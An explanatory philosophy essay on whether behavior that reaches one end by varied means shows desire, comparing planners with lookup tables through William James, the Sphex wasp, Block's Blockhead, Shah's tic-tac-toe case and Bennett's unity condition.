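# Lookup Tables, Memorized Repertoires and Flexible Goal Pursuit

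## What is flexible goal pursuit, and why is it taken as a sign of wanting?

Flexible goal pursuit is behavior that reaches the same end by different actions when circumstances differ. A commuter whose train doesn't come takes the bus, and if the bus is full she walks. Philosophers of biology often call this plasticity, though means-variability is a more descriptive name. This flexibility is a large part of why people think the commuter wants to get to work and isn't just in the habit of boarding the 8:15. Psychologists have long drawn the same conclusion about animals that get around obstacles. Whether AI systems want things is now a question too, since they often try a second method when the first one fails.

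The inference has a gap, because a system might store a response for each situation it could meet, each suited to the same end. Its actions would vary with circumstances just as the commuter's do, but it would work nothing out when it acted. Whether such a system would want anything depends partly on what wanting is and on what "flexible" means.

### The action-based theory of desire

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), defines it by dispositions to act. In the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A disposition can exist when nothing triggers it, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. A person can therefore want a yellow mango without trying to get one, as long as she would get one if it were more convenient.

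This version attributes too many desires. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore add belief to the definition, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Janet would go to the fridge, go to the store or ask a friend, depending on where she thought the mangoes were.

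Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Jason Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. Someone desires that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true supposing her beliefs were true. She believes that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires supposing p and her other beliefs were true. If Janet goes to the fridge for a mango and finds it empty, she still wanted one, because the trip would have got her a mango if her belief about the fridge had been true. No single act reveals a desire by itself, because the desire it points to depends on the person's beliefs. The same walk to the kitchen would point to a different desire if Janet believed that the fridge held only beer.

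The action-based theory of desire still faces objections. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way out of nerves, though he does not want to double fault. Other philosophers argue that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any desire. Rival theories locate desire in pleasure, in the appearance of goodness, in attention or in reward-based learning. On a purely pleasure-based theory, no pattern of action would amount to wanting, however flexible it was. The stored-response problem is most serious for the action-based theory, because on that theory a sufficiently rich pattern of action might seem to be enough for wanting.

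### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James gave the classic statement of why means-variability matters in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles lodge beneath the glass, while the frog explores until it finds a way down and round the rim. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, whereas for the lover the end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely". James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice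 of means, to be the "mark and criterion" of mentality.

The belief-involving theory explains why this should separate desire from reflex. A simple reflex links one response to one kind of stimulus, and if the response stops working, the link does nothing to make a better response more likely. A creature with a desire does what it believes will work. When the wall goes up, its beliefs change and so does its action, but it still pursues the same end. The philosopher Susan Hurley writes in *Making Sense of Animals* that means and end can "decouple", meaning that an agent can try, err and try something else. The stutterer fails this test, since she presumably would not look for another way to stutter if her stutter went away.

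Physiologists of James's time used the test on frogs. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded that the movement had a purpose, because a mechanism would not switch feet, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other when the first is empty. James reported the argument but withheld judgment on its conclusion. Although the wiping passed the test for purpose, he explained it mechanically in his next chapter, by arrangements of cells in the spinal cord, and compared its regularity to that of a jumping-jack.

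Later attempts to turn the test into a definition also ran into trouble. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the best known, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system, plasticity and persistence. Persistence means staying on course through internal adjustments when something disturbs the system. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so reaching one endpoint from many starting points is not enough to make a system goal-directed, and Nagel needed a further condition to exclude the marble. Okasha judges that no definition of this kind has worked. A system's behavior is compatible with many different goals. People also often want something without showing either mark, as when they pursue it briefly, meet an obstacle and give up. Means-variability is better understood as evidence of wanting than as what wanting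 is.

### The digger wasp

The standard warning against trusting that evidence is a story about a wasp. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told it in 1963, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. A female *Sphex* wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check that all is well, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In Wooldridge's telling, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Her apparent foresight was a fixed sequence of steps, each triggered by a cue. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behavior.

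In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the popular version overstates the wasp's rigidity. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also reported that some wasps of the same species learned quickly. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 popular biology book, included a contrary result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left it out. The main trials Keijzer collected had the following results.

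| Observer | Wasps | Result when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the visit forty times; others in the colony were as stubborn |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | The first wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repeats; its neighbors did so sooner or later |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Took the prey straight in after four to seven repeats |
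| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to twenty repeats before the wasp broke off |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up searching, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repetition may also be useful. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the tunnel so that they could come out head first and grip the caterpillar. Brockmann thought the repeated positioning kept prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. Teschner also watched a wasp nesting on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away before she could seize it. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and drew it in. He took this to be a new strategy, which is what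 James's criterion requires.

The story still illustrates how to test whether an act depends on its outcome or on a cue, by changing the situation so that the usual act no longer works. A wasp that repeats the visit forty times is fairly clearly responding to a cue, but one that drags the cricket straight in is harder to interpret.

### Two readings of "it would find another way"

*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses the wasps that escaped the loop. Such a wasp acts as though it can reason that a policy which failed last time will probably fail again. The page also suggests that the wasp may have been following a higher-level if-then rule for skipping a step when a routine stalls, which would look the same to an observer.

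"It would find another way" can therefore mean two things. It may describe a process, in which a creature faced with an obstacle works out which other action would achieve its end. Or it may describe only a pattern of possible behavior, in which some other suitable act would occur if the obstacle were present. On an account that Okasha takes from the psychologist Louise Barrett, hunting *Portia* spiders show the pattern without the process. They take long detours round obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they seem to survey the ground before setting out. But on this account they don't plan. They choose each move by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, and the rule leads them along the most direct route. The process can also occur without the pattern, as when a person thinks hard about how to get past a locked door but settles on a plan that can't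 work.

Both readings have support in James. By his criterion, an observer looks for an end that stays fixed while the means vary. But he explains this pattern by the process behind it, saying that in intelligent agents the idea of the unrealized end helps determine what they do. He also wrote that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts, such as shutting the eye against a cinder, from willed ones, such as running for a train, because both suit the occasion.

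Stalnaker's definition is closer to the pattern reading, because it requires a disposition to act in certain ways but doesn't specify what produces that disposition. In a passage Stanley quotes, he held that the particular form in which an agent represents possibilities is not essential to what it believes or desires. He did insist that the agent represent them somehow, and a defender of the process reading can ask whether a store of ready-made responses represents any possibilities at all. Okasha argues that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behavior. A system could meet this condition without working out means to its goal, by comparing its present state with a represented goal and applying the same correction every time.

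Ned Block and Jonathan Bennett have examined this ambiguity in different ways. Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a rule against attributing wants to a system when a single mechanism accounts for the behavior in question.

### Policies, tables and repertoires

A few terms help distinguish the two readings. A policy is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does, however the system produces it. Two systems can share a policy and have nothing else in common. Counterfactual breadth is the range of situations, actual and possible, in which a system would act in a way that serves the goal. Breadth is a property of the policy, so the pattern reading is a claim only about breadth.

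A lookup table is a mechanism that stores pairs of inputs and responses, and acts by finding the entry that matches the current input. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* gives the example of a rule that prescribes a particular move for a particular state of the chess board. Online means-end computation is a mechanism that works out, at the time of action ("online"), which available action would bring about the goal. The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2010) with an ordinary case. He needs a haircut that morning. The nearby barber will want to discuss philosophy, and the barber in Camden Town is better. The underground will be crowded and the weather is good, so he puts on his walking shoes.

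A repertoire lies between these. It is a finite stock of learned routines that a system can trigger and perhaps adjust or combine. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, argues that other animals are limited in roughly this way. They use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach some end, whereas humans can learn from observation that an untried means would work. A large repertoire can look like invention. When a road closes, a driver who has memorized only one route is lost, but one who has memorized thirty will usually have another to use, and may seem to a passenger to be working out the way as she goes. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts memorizing turns with learning the street map, which lets a driver plot a path between points she has never connected before. Breadth and computation therefore tend to go together, and people readily infer computation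 from breadth. That inference is only as strong as the reasons for ruling out a large memorized repertoire.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to continue text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on tasks, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the trained model answers, its weights stay fixed and only the text changes. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This text includes the user's request, the model's own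 words so far, including any intermediate reasoning, and the results of any programs it has run.

A language model thus has a policy in the sense just defined, which maps the text so far to the probabilities of what comes next. *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* lists neural networks separately from lookup tables. It classes them as parametric functions, meaning that a designer specifies the structure and an algorithm then finds the numerical values. This classification does not settle how a trained network arrives at a particular answer. Suppose a model working as a programmer runs a command, gets an error and tries a different command that works. It may have recalled a fix that appeared many times in its training text, joined parts of several fixes, or worked out from the error what would succeed.

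## How could a lookup table appear to pursue a goal?

A lookup table with a suitable entry for each obstacle can seem to pursue a goal that appears in none of its entries. According to *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people who study the structure of agents often use such tables as an example of a system that behaves like an agent without being built like one.

### Three corridors and eight rows

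Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach a charger in another room. Three corridors lead there. The north corridor is the shortest, the middle one is longer and the south one is the longest. Any of them may be blocked, and a camera in the hall shows which are open.

One version of the robot plans, using a map stored in its program that gives the length of each corridor and the position of the charger. It rules out the blocked corridors, compares the distances along the open ones and picks the shortest. If every corridor is blocked, it waits. This is a very simple case of online means-end computation.

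Another version has no map. It has the table below and a program that finds the row matching the camera's report.

| North | Middle | South | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | take north |
| open | open | blocked | take north |
| open | blocked | open | take north |
| open | blocked | blocked | take north |
| blocked | open | open | take middle |
| blocked | open | blocked | take middle |
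| blocked | blocked | open | take south |
| blocked | blocked | blocked | wait |

Someone watching from the hall would see no difference between the two robots. If she blocks the north corridor, both take the middle one, and if she blocks that too, both go south. Both keep the end fixed and vary the means, as William James required.

The table doesn't contain the word "charger", and any single row could belong to a robot with a different goal. The goal is apparent only from the rows taken together. With four possible actions in each of eight rows, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fill in the table. Only 24 of them make the robot take an open corridor whenever there is one and wait otherwise, and just one of those 24 always sends it down the shortest open corridor.

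Each extra corridor doubles the number of rows, so a table for ten corridors needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. If the charger may also be in any of four rooms, the table needs 4,096. Each row could hold a full list of turns for the robot to follow. If each row held only one turn, the input would also have to include the robot's position.

Roboticists have proposed controlling robots in roughly this way. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, suggested giving a robot one "universal plan" that compactly represents every ordinary plan. The robot carries out different parts of it depending on what its surroundings do at the time. Ginsberg criticized the idea in *Universal Planning* (1989), where he defined a universal plan as a function from possible situations to actions the robot can carry out immediately. He pictured the robot looking up its current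 situation in a large table.

### Block's conversation machine

The best-known table of this kind holds a conversation. Block designed it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The definition therefore requires counterfactual breadth, meaning that the machine must also be able to reply to remarks the judge could have made but didn't.

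Block starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. This set is finite because a person can type only a limited number of letters in that time. By one rough estimate, it has about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ members.

Block keeps only the strings from this set that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense. If the judge goes first and the parties take turns of one sentence each, every even-numbered sentence must be a reasonable thing to say at that point. The standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense". Block imagines a large and clever team compiling the list with a very large grant. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

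The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

He also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each opening remark the judge might make. The programmers write one reply under each branch, and the tree branches again under that reply for everything the judge might type next. The machine keeps its place in the tree and moves down one branch at a time. This avoids a lot of duplication, because the tree stores the shared beginning of similar conversations only once.

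McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, shows that a list of strings and a tree can do the same job. Each point in the tree where the machine must reply corresponds to one sequence of remarks by the judge, and the tree contains only one reply at that point. The tree is therefore a lookup table in which each key is the judge's remarks so far and each entry is the machine's next reply. The keys can leave out the machine's own sentences because the judge's remarks determine them.

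A table like this can appear to remember. Suppose the judge types that his name is Pradeep and asks for it half an hour later. The machine can't store the name, but it answers correctly because the conversations that follow "My name is Pradeep" contain "Pradeep" at that point, while those that follow "My name is Fred" contain "Fred". If the judge proposes several games of tic-tac-toe, the machine can play each one differently, even though nothing in it is random, because each game begins at a different place in the tree. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott stores a time with each character to reproduce her pauses.

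The same method would produce persistence. Suppose the programmers model an aunt who is anxious to find out whether her nephew has a job. She asks him directly. If he changes the subject, she asks what he does all day, and if he jokes about that, she asks how he pays his rent. The programmers wrote all of these questions beforehand, on different branches. To the nephew, she would seem determined to get an answer.

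The machine has no information about events after its strings were written. Block replies that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of current events, and that the team could choose to simulate a Robinson Crusoe. The machine also works only for tests up to a fixed length, but Block points out that people have a limit too, since few could pass a ninety-year Turing test. McDermott adds that the judges must not compare notes, because they might notice that the same table produced the replies in all their conversations.

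### From typed sentences to a whole body

Typed sentences are easy to list because they use a small set of characters. But light, sound and pressure seem to vary continuously, which would give a body infinitely many possible inputs. Block has two replies to this objection.

The first draws on what physiologists know about the senses. He imagines covering a person's sense organs with a surface that rounds off every stimulus, so that a value of 0.111... becomes 0.11. If the rounding were fine enough, it would not change what the person thought or did. The rounded values could then serve as the inputs, and only finitely many sequences of them could occur in a finite period.

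Block relies more on his second reply, which is about the concept of intelligence. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians were otherwise like us, nobody would take their eyes as a reason to deny that they were intelligent. A three-by-three grid of dots can show only 2⁹ = 512 pictures, and two pictures in a row can form 262,144 sequences. A realistic eye would need vastly more, but the number would still be finite for any given length of time. An intelligent being could therefore have a finite number of possible input histories, and programmers could in principle choose a movement for each one. The resulting robot would act in every possible situation as intelligently as a person.

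Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson develop this robot in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their 2007 textbook on the philosophy of mind. They imagine listing every combination of light, pressure, gravity and other inputs that could reach the surface of an ordinary man, Jones, in the first moment of his life, along with what he would do in response to each. They then add every input that could follow and what he would do next, and continue until the list covers 150 years of life, to be safe. A chip with this tree on it controls a body that looks like his. Philosophers call the result Blockhead. It behaves as Jones does, and would still have done so if his life had gone differently. The chip inside the body connects its inputs to its outputs, so no puppeteer is involved.

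McDermott no longer thinks that anyone has specified such a tree well enough to imagine it. If the tree includes only inputs that could physically occur, its builder needs a model of everything that might affect the robot, even a jet passing overhead or an opponent's next shot at ping-pong. If it includes every mathematically possible input, nearly all of its branches describe a world of white noise. His objection is about specifying what belongs in the table, so it doesn't affect the argument that a body with quantized senses has finitely many input histories in a given time.

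### A table that takes detours

The charger robot's eight-row table depends on a camera that reports every obstacle before the robot sets out. People usually meet obstacles on the way. A table can handle those obstacles too if its rows depend on everything the robot has observed so far. Russell and Norvig describe such a program, the "table-driven agent", in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. It adds each new observation to a list of the earlier ones and then looks up the whole list.

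In a simpler version of the example, the robot has no camera, only a single sensor with four possible readings: hall (H), open way ahead (O), blocked way ahead (B) and charger (C). The north corridor is two steps long, the middle one three and the south one five. There is a crate at the far end of the north corridor. The planning robot and the table robot behave as follows.

| Step | Reading | What the planner computes | Row in the table | What both robots do |
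|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | North is the shortest route | H | Enter north corridor |
| 2 | O | The charger is ahead | HO | Go forward |
| 3 | B | North is closed, and the other routes start in the hall | HOB | Return to hall |
| 4 | H | Middle is the shortest route left | HOBH | Enter middle corridor |
| 5 | O | The charger is ahead | HOBHO | Go forward |
| 6 | O | The charger is ahead | HOBHOO | Go forward |
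| 7 | O | The charger is ahead | HOBHOOO | Go forward |
| 8 | C | The robot has arrived | HOBHOOOC | Connect to charger |

The sensor gives the same reading at steps 1 and 4, but the robots enter different corridors at the two steps. A table with one row for each of the four readings couldn't do this. It would send the robot up the north corridor, back to the hall and up the north corridor again until the battery ran out, much like Fabre's wasp with her cricket. Longer keys prevent this loop without the robot having to work out that its first attempt failed.

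Longer keys also mean many more rows. With four possible readings, there are 4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 histories of exactly 20 observations, or about 10¹². The robot also needs rows for the shorter histories it passes through on the way. If P is the set of possible observations and T is the number that the robot receives in its lifetime, then the number of rows is

|P| + |P|² + ... + |P|ᵀ.

For four readings and 20 steps, this comes to about 1.5 × 10¹² rows. A complete table includes many rows that would never be used in this building. For instance, the robot starts in the hall, so the first reading can't be C unless the sensor is faulty.

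There is a simple way to fill the table so that it always matches the planner. Write π(o₁, ..., oₜ) for the action that the planner chooses after the observations o₁ to oₜ. For every history up to 20 observations long, run the planner on that history and copy its action into the row:

table[o₁, ..., oₜ] = π(o₁, ..., oₜ).

The two robots now have the same policy, so no series of obstacles can make them act differently within 20 steps. McDermott proves a similar result for conversation. He considers a program that repeatedly reads a remark, updates its stored information and replies, stopping after an hour. A series of mechanical changes turns it into a long set of if-then instructions equivalent to Block's table. The main change is to write out each pass through the loop separately, which software engineers already do to speed up programs. If the original program makes random choices, the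 builder can generate the random numbers in advance and store them.

Russell and Norvig call a policy the "agent function" and the mechanism that implements it the "agent program". They think building agents from tables is hopeless in practice, but grant that the table-driven agent "does do what we want", because it implements the right function.

### Tic-tac-toe with the winning rule reversed

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe, and the comparison seems to distinguish the planner from the table after all. One program uses minimax, which looks ahead through every way the game could go and scores each finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backward to the present position, assuming that the program will always choose its own best move and that its opponent will always choose the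 move that is worst for the program. The other program looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. Such a table could exist because tic-tac-toe has only 765 different positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same.

The two programs play the game identically. Shah then reverses the winning rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Suppose X has the top-left and top-middle squares, O has the middle-left and center squares, and it is X's turn. Under the old rule, X wins by taking the top-right square. The table still gives that move, which now loses at once. The minimax program works through the possible games under the new rule and finds a safer move, such as the bottom-left square, after which X can secure at least a draw.

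According to Shah, when people say an agent is pursuing a goal, they mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The minimax program seems to be trying to win because, unlike the table, it still plays well when the winning condition changes. One could still say the table's goal is to carry out its own list of moves, but Shah thinks this goal is so odd and complicated that it may not count.

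Tan and Motani (2022) tested a similar case by putting a brick on a tic-tac-toe board and moving it between training and testing. In a round-robin tournament, minimax and another search method, Monte Carlo tree search, handled the change better than AlphaZero, which learns from games against itself. AlphaZero is not a lookup table, but the result suggests that what a program learns on one board may carry over poorly to another, even when the program, like AlphaZero, also searches ahead during play.

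But Shah's minimax program takes in the position and the rules, whereas the table takes in only the position. If nobody gave the minimax program the new rule, it would go on trying to get three in a row and would lose too. To make the comparison fair, we could put a card beside the board that reads "three in a row wins" or "three in a row loses", and include the card in the table's input. That would at most double the number of rows. With the right moves in the new rows, the table would play as well as minimax under either rule.

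Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make the same point about chess. Someone who plays from a tree of moves prepared by experts is helpless if a single rule changes. The experts could allow for this by adding branches for the possible rule changes at each stage, with the best reply under each. This would make an enormous tree even larger, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson see no new difficulty in principle.

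A table can cover a rule change that shows up only in the results, so a card isn't strictly necessary. Suppose the table's keys include the moves and scores of earlier games. Some rows will describe a series in which a player made three in a row and was scored as the loser. If those rows hold moves suited to the reversed rule, the table may lose the first game and play well from the second. A planner that had to infer the rule from the scores could do no better in the first game.

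Shah's case therefore gives a good reason to deny that one particular table was trying to win, but only because that table lacked suitable rows for some situations. A table with enough suitable rows would meet Shah's own standard, which concerns how wide a range of possible circumstances a system would make moves that serve the goal in. An observer could predict such a table's moves in new circumstances by asking which move would best achieve the goal.

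### Complete and partial tables

Shah's table covers every position on the board and still fails, so it matters what a table is complete for. A complete table has an entry for every possible history of a particular set of inputs, up to a particular length. The eight-row table is complete for a robot whose only input is the state of three corridors. If somebody moves the charger to another room, the camera input stays the same, and the robot drives to where the charger used to be. The planning robot makes the same mistake until somebody updates its map. The 4,096-row table handles the move if the charger is in one of its four rooms and the robot receives the charger's position as an input. Even the table with a trillion rows has no entry for the robot to use after the twenty-first observation.

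A complete table can also have bad entries. All 65,536 ways of filling the eight rows produce complete tables, but most of these tables would sometimes send the robot toward a blocked corridor or leave it waiting beside an open one.

A partial table has entries for only some possible inputs, and what it does with the others depends on its design. Ginsberg distinguishes two designs in the proposals he criticizes. In one, the robot follows an approximate table everywhere, even where the action has nothing to do with its goal. In the other, some entries are instructions to plan. Suppose the charger robot's builder leaves out the row in which only the south corridor is open. If the default action is to take the north corridor, the robot drives up to the obstacle there and gets stuck. If the default is to run the planner, the robot goes south, as it would with the complete table.

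A failure in an unusual situation can therefore reveal a missing row. Success is harder to interpret, because the robot may have used a stored entry or planned only on that occasion.

Ginsberg gives an example of a response that seems especially hard to store. Schoppers had imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered around and sometimes knocked them over or moved them. Ginsberg considers what he would do if the baby kept moving the first block whenever he went to fetch the second. He might carry both blocks at once, put the second one down first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on details such as where the baby was and whose baby it was. A table that took only the positions of the blocks as input could never match him, but a complete table that also took all those details as input could have a row for that exact situation, with locking the baby in the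 bathroom as the stored action.

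## Would a table that covered every situation want anything?

Blockhead, a robot that chooses each action by looking it up in a table of every possible input history, would be hard to distinguish from a hungry person at lunchtime. If there is bread in the kitchen, it makes a sandwich. If the bread is moldy, it walks to the shop, and if the shop is shut, it asks a neighbor. The table has a row for every obstacle its senses can register. Philosophers disagree about whether Blockhead wants to eat. Some think that behaving suitably in every possible situation is enough for wanting. Others think that wanting also depends on how the behavior is produced, and that looking it up in a table doesn't qualify.

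### The case for breadth alone

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best makes sense of its overall pattern of behavior. Its best-known defenders are Dennett and Donald Davidson. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, explains the view by imagining an Ideal Interpreter, a person who never misapplies the rules people use to work out what someone thinks. Dennett's interpreter films her subject unseen from every angle and studies the films. Davidson's interpreter starts without knowing the language and has to learn what people mean and believe from the sounds they make and the circumstances in which they make them. On both versions, the subject believes and wants exactly what the interpreter would conclude, and she doesn't need to examine the inside of the subject's head to reach that conclusion.

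Dennett developed the idea by considering how to predict a chess computer's moves. Predicting them from the computer's physics or design is hopelessly complicated in practice. It is much easier to treat the computer as an opponent that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he holds that a believer is simply a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts. The strategy works as well for Blockhead as for the man it copies. An observer who assumes that Blockhead wants lunch can predict that it will get some, without knowing whether it will go to the kitchen or the shop.

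Someone with a copy of the table could make the same predictions without mentioning wants. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, answers a general form of this objection. He grants that some enormously long list of physical conditions would match the predictions of the intentional stance exactly. But a list of that kind must also exist for "is a herbivore", and biologists don't conclude that there are no herbivores. A being that used physics to predict each case separately would still notice a simple regularity in its predictions, but couldn't explain it without the intentional stance. Blockhead's table is close to such a list, and on Dennett's reasoning, its existence doesn't make the pattern in its rows any less real.

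Pelczar (2026), in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, accepts that Blockhead has beliefs and desires. In his version, Blockhead's brain is a computer running a spreadsheet workbook. He gives two arguments that having beliefs and desires is a matter of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, regardless of what happens in between.

He argues that a person's desires are whatever mainly causes the behavior that others take as a sign of desire, and that the main cause is the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. He also argues from evolution. Brains evolved to think, and natural selection favored them mainly for how they made bodies respond. Their internal wiring mattered to selection chiefly because it produced those responses, although it also affected other things, such as how much energy brains used.

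Both arguments depend on the word "mainly". A critic can reply that desires are the inner states underlying the input-output pattern, or those states together with the pattern. Pelczar acknowledges this reply, but says it succeeds only if the critic has a good reason to think the inner states are necessary. His arguments therefore mostly shift the burden of proof to the critic.

There is also a practical argument from AI safety for judging goal-directedness by breadth alone. People want to know how strongly an AI system pursues goals so they can predict whether it will be safe and useful. Both depend only on what the system does. If two systems would do the same things in every environment, a difference in their ratings would predict nothing, so they should get the same rating even if one contains a giant table and the other a planner.

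This argument is too hasty, because a property can be useful for predicting behavior even if behavior alone doesn't determine it. Anger helps people predict whether someone will throw a punch, but anger is not a pattern of punching. Two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous if one is tired and goes to bed. Someone can also act angry without being angry.

The argument also depends on a comparison that nobody will ever have to make. A complete table for a generally intelligent machine is far too large to build, and two buildable machines that always behaved alike would probably work in much the same way. Ideas that suit the infinite case may be poor guides to finite machines. An engineer who measures rocket parts doesn't need a notion of length that still works at the speed of light. Knowing how a real system works helps people predict what it will do. The Go program AlphaGo searches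 through possible games with the help of a neural network that evaluates positions. The network plays well without the search, but someone who knows that it isn't searching can better predict how it will play on unfamiliar boards. This is a good reason to look inside real machines, but it doesn't show that a complete table would lack goals.

Dennett doesn't take such tables seriously either. He compares Blockhead to a cow that gives birth to an exact copy of a shark, and thinks a biologist would take a question about the animal's species as a joke. Physicists find that things that attract iron also have a certain internal alignment. If they found something that attracted iron without it, they would have more important worries than whether to call it a magnet. Similarly, Dennett thinks that belief requires inner structure, and that a head full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs. A believer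 without that structure would refute his whole theory, but he is confident that none will turn up, because he expects anything that passes the Turing test in the actual world to be a thinking agent. His interpretationism is therefore a theory about the systems people might really meet, and it gives less support to the claim that Blockhead has desires than the bare statement of the view suggests.

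### Bennett's unity condition

If goal explanations are only a convenience, somebody could apply them to anything that moves. Bennett wants a principle that limits them. For example, one can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, or that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second statement covers exactly the same behavior without mentioning a goal. Bennett thinks the second should replace the first, which he counts as false, though it may be useful as an illustration.

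He generalizes this into what he calls the unity condition. Let G be a kind of goal, such as food. A system x genuinely pursues G only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these requirements:

- On every occasion in the class, x behaved as it did because it took that behavior to be the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalization covers the class.

Bennett defines a mechanistic generalization as one in which all the inputs belong to one sensory kind and all the outputs to one motor kind. The inputs may differ in a few parameters, such as how far away a fly is, and so may the outputs. Whether stimuli belong to one sensory kind depends on what they are like for the animal. If a predator can always tell frightened prey by one characteristic smell, its inputs belong to a single sensory kind, even if a human observer sees only a variety of frightened animals.

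Most mammals seek food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many sights, smells and sounds. These inputs share only one feature, which is that each is evidence that some movement available to the animal would lead to food. Bennett calls a group of inputs united in this way an evidential kind. Explaining behavior by a goal is legitimate when no simpler explanation unites the behavior, because the goal explanation then supports predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow".

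The condition is a matter of degree. A system that uses thousands of mechanisms to reach one kind of goal clearly meets it, while one that uses a few is a doubtful case. Bennett also thinks the condition fits people's intuitions. A chameleon that shoots out its tongue at a fly seems to want the fly. He expects that if biologists found one simple mechanism linking the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

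The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature may want flies even if it has only one way of catching them. Bennett replies that such a creature can satisfy the condition if it makes that one kind of movement in response to many kinds of cue. If it responds to only one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong reason to say that it wants anything. He adds that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found it.

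### Does the table pass?

Blockhead's table meets the definition just given. Among its rows for getting food, one links the smell of toast to walking downstairs, and another links the sight of a shop sign to reaching for a wallet. The inputs don't all belong to one sensory kind, nor the outputs to one motor kind. The rows belong together only because each movement is a way to get food.

But Bennett says the thermostat has no goals because a single mechanism explains its behavior. By a single mechanism, he means one kind of causal chain that can be specified without mentioning beliefs or goals. Blockhead also seems to have just one mechanism, since its chip runs the same search whether it is getting lunch or tying a shoe. If "find the matching row" counts as a single mechanism in Bennett's sense, Blockhead has no goals either.

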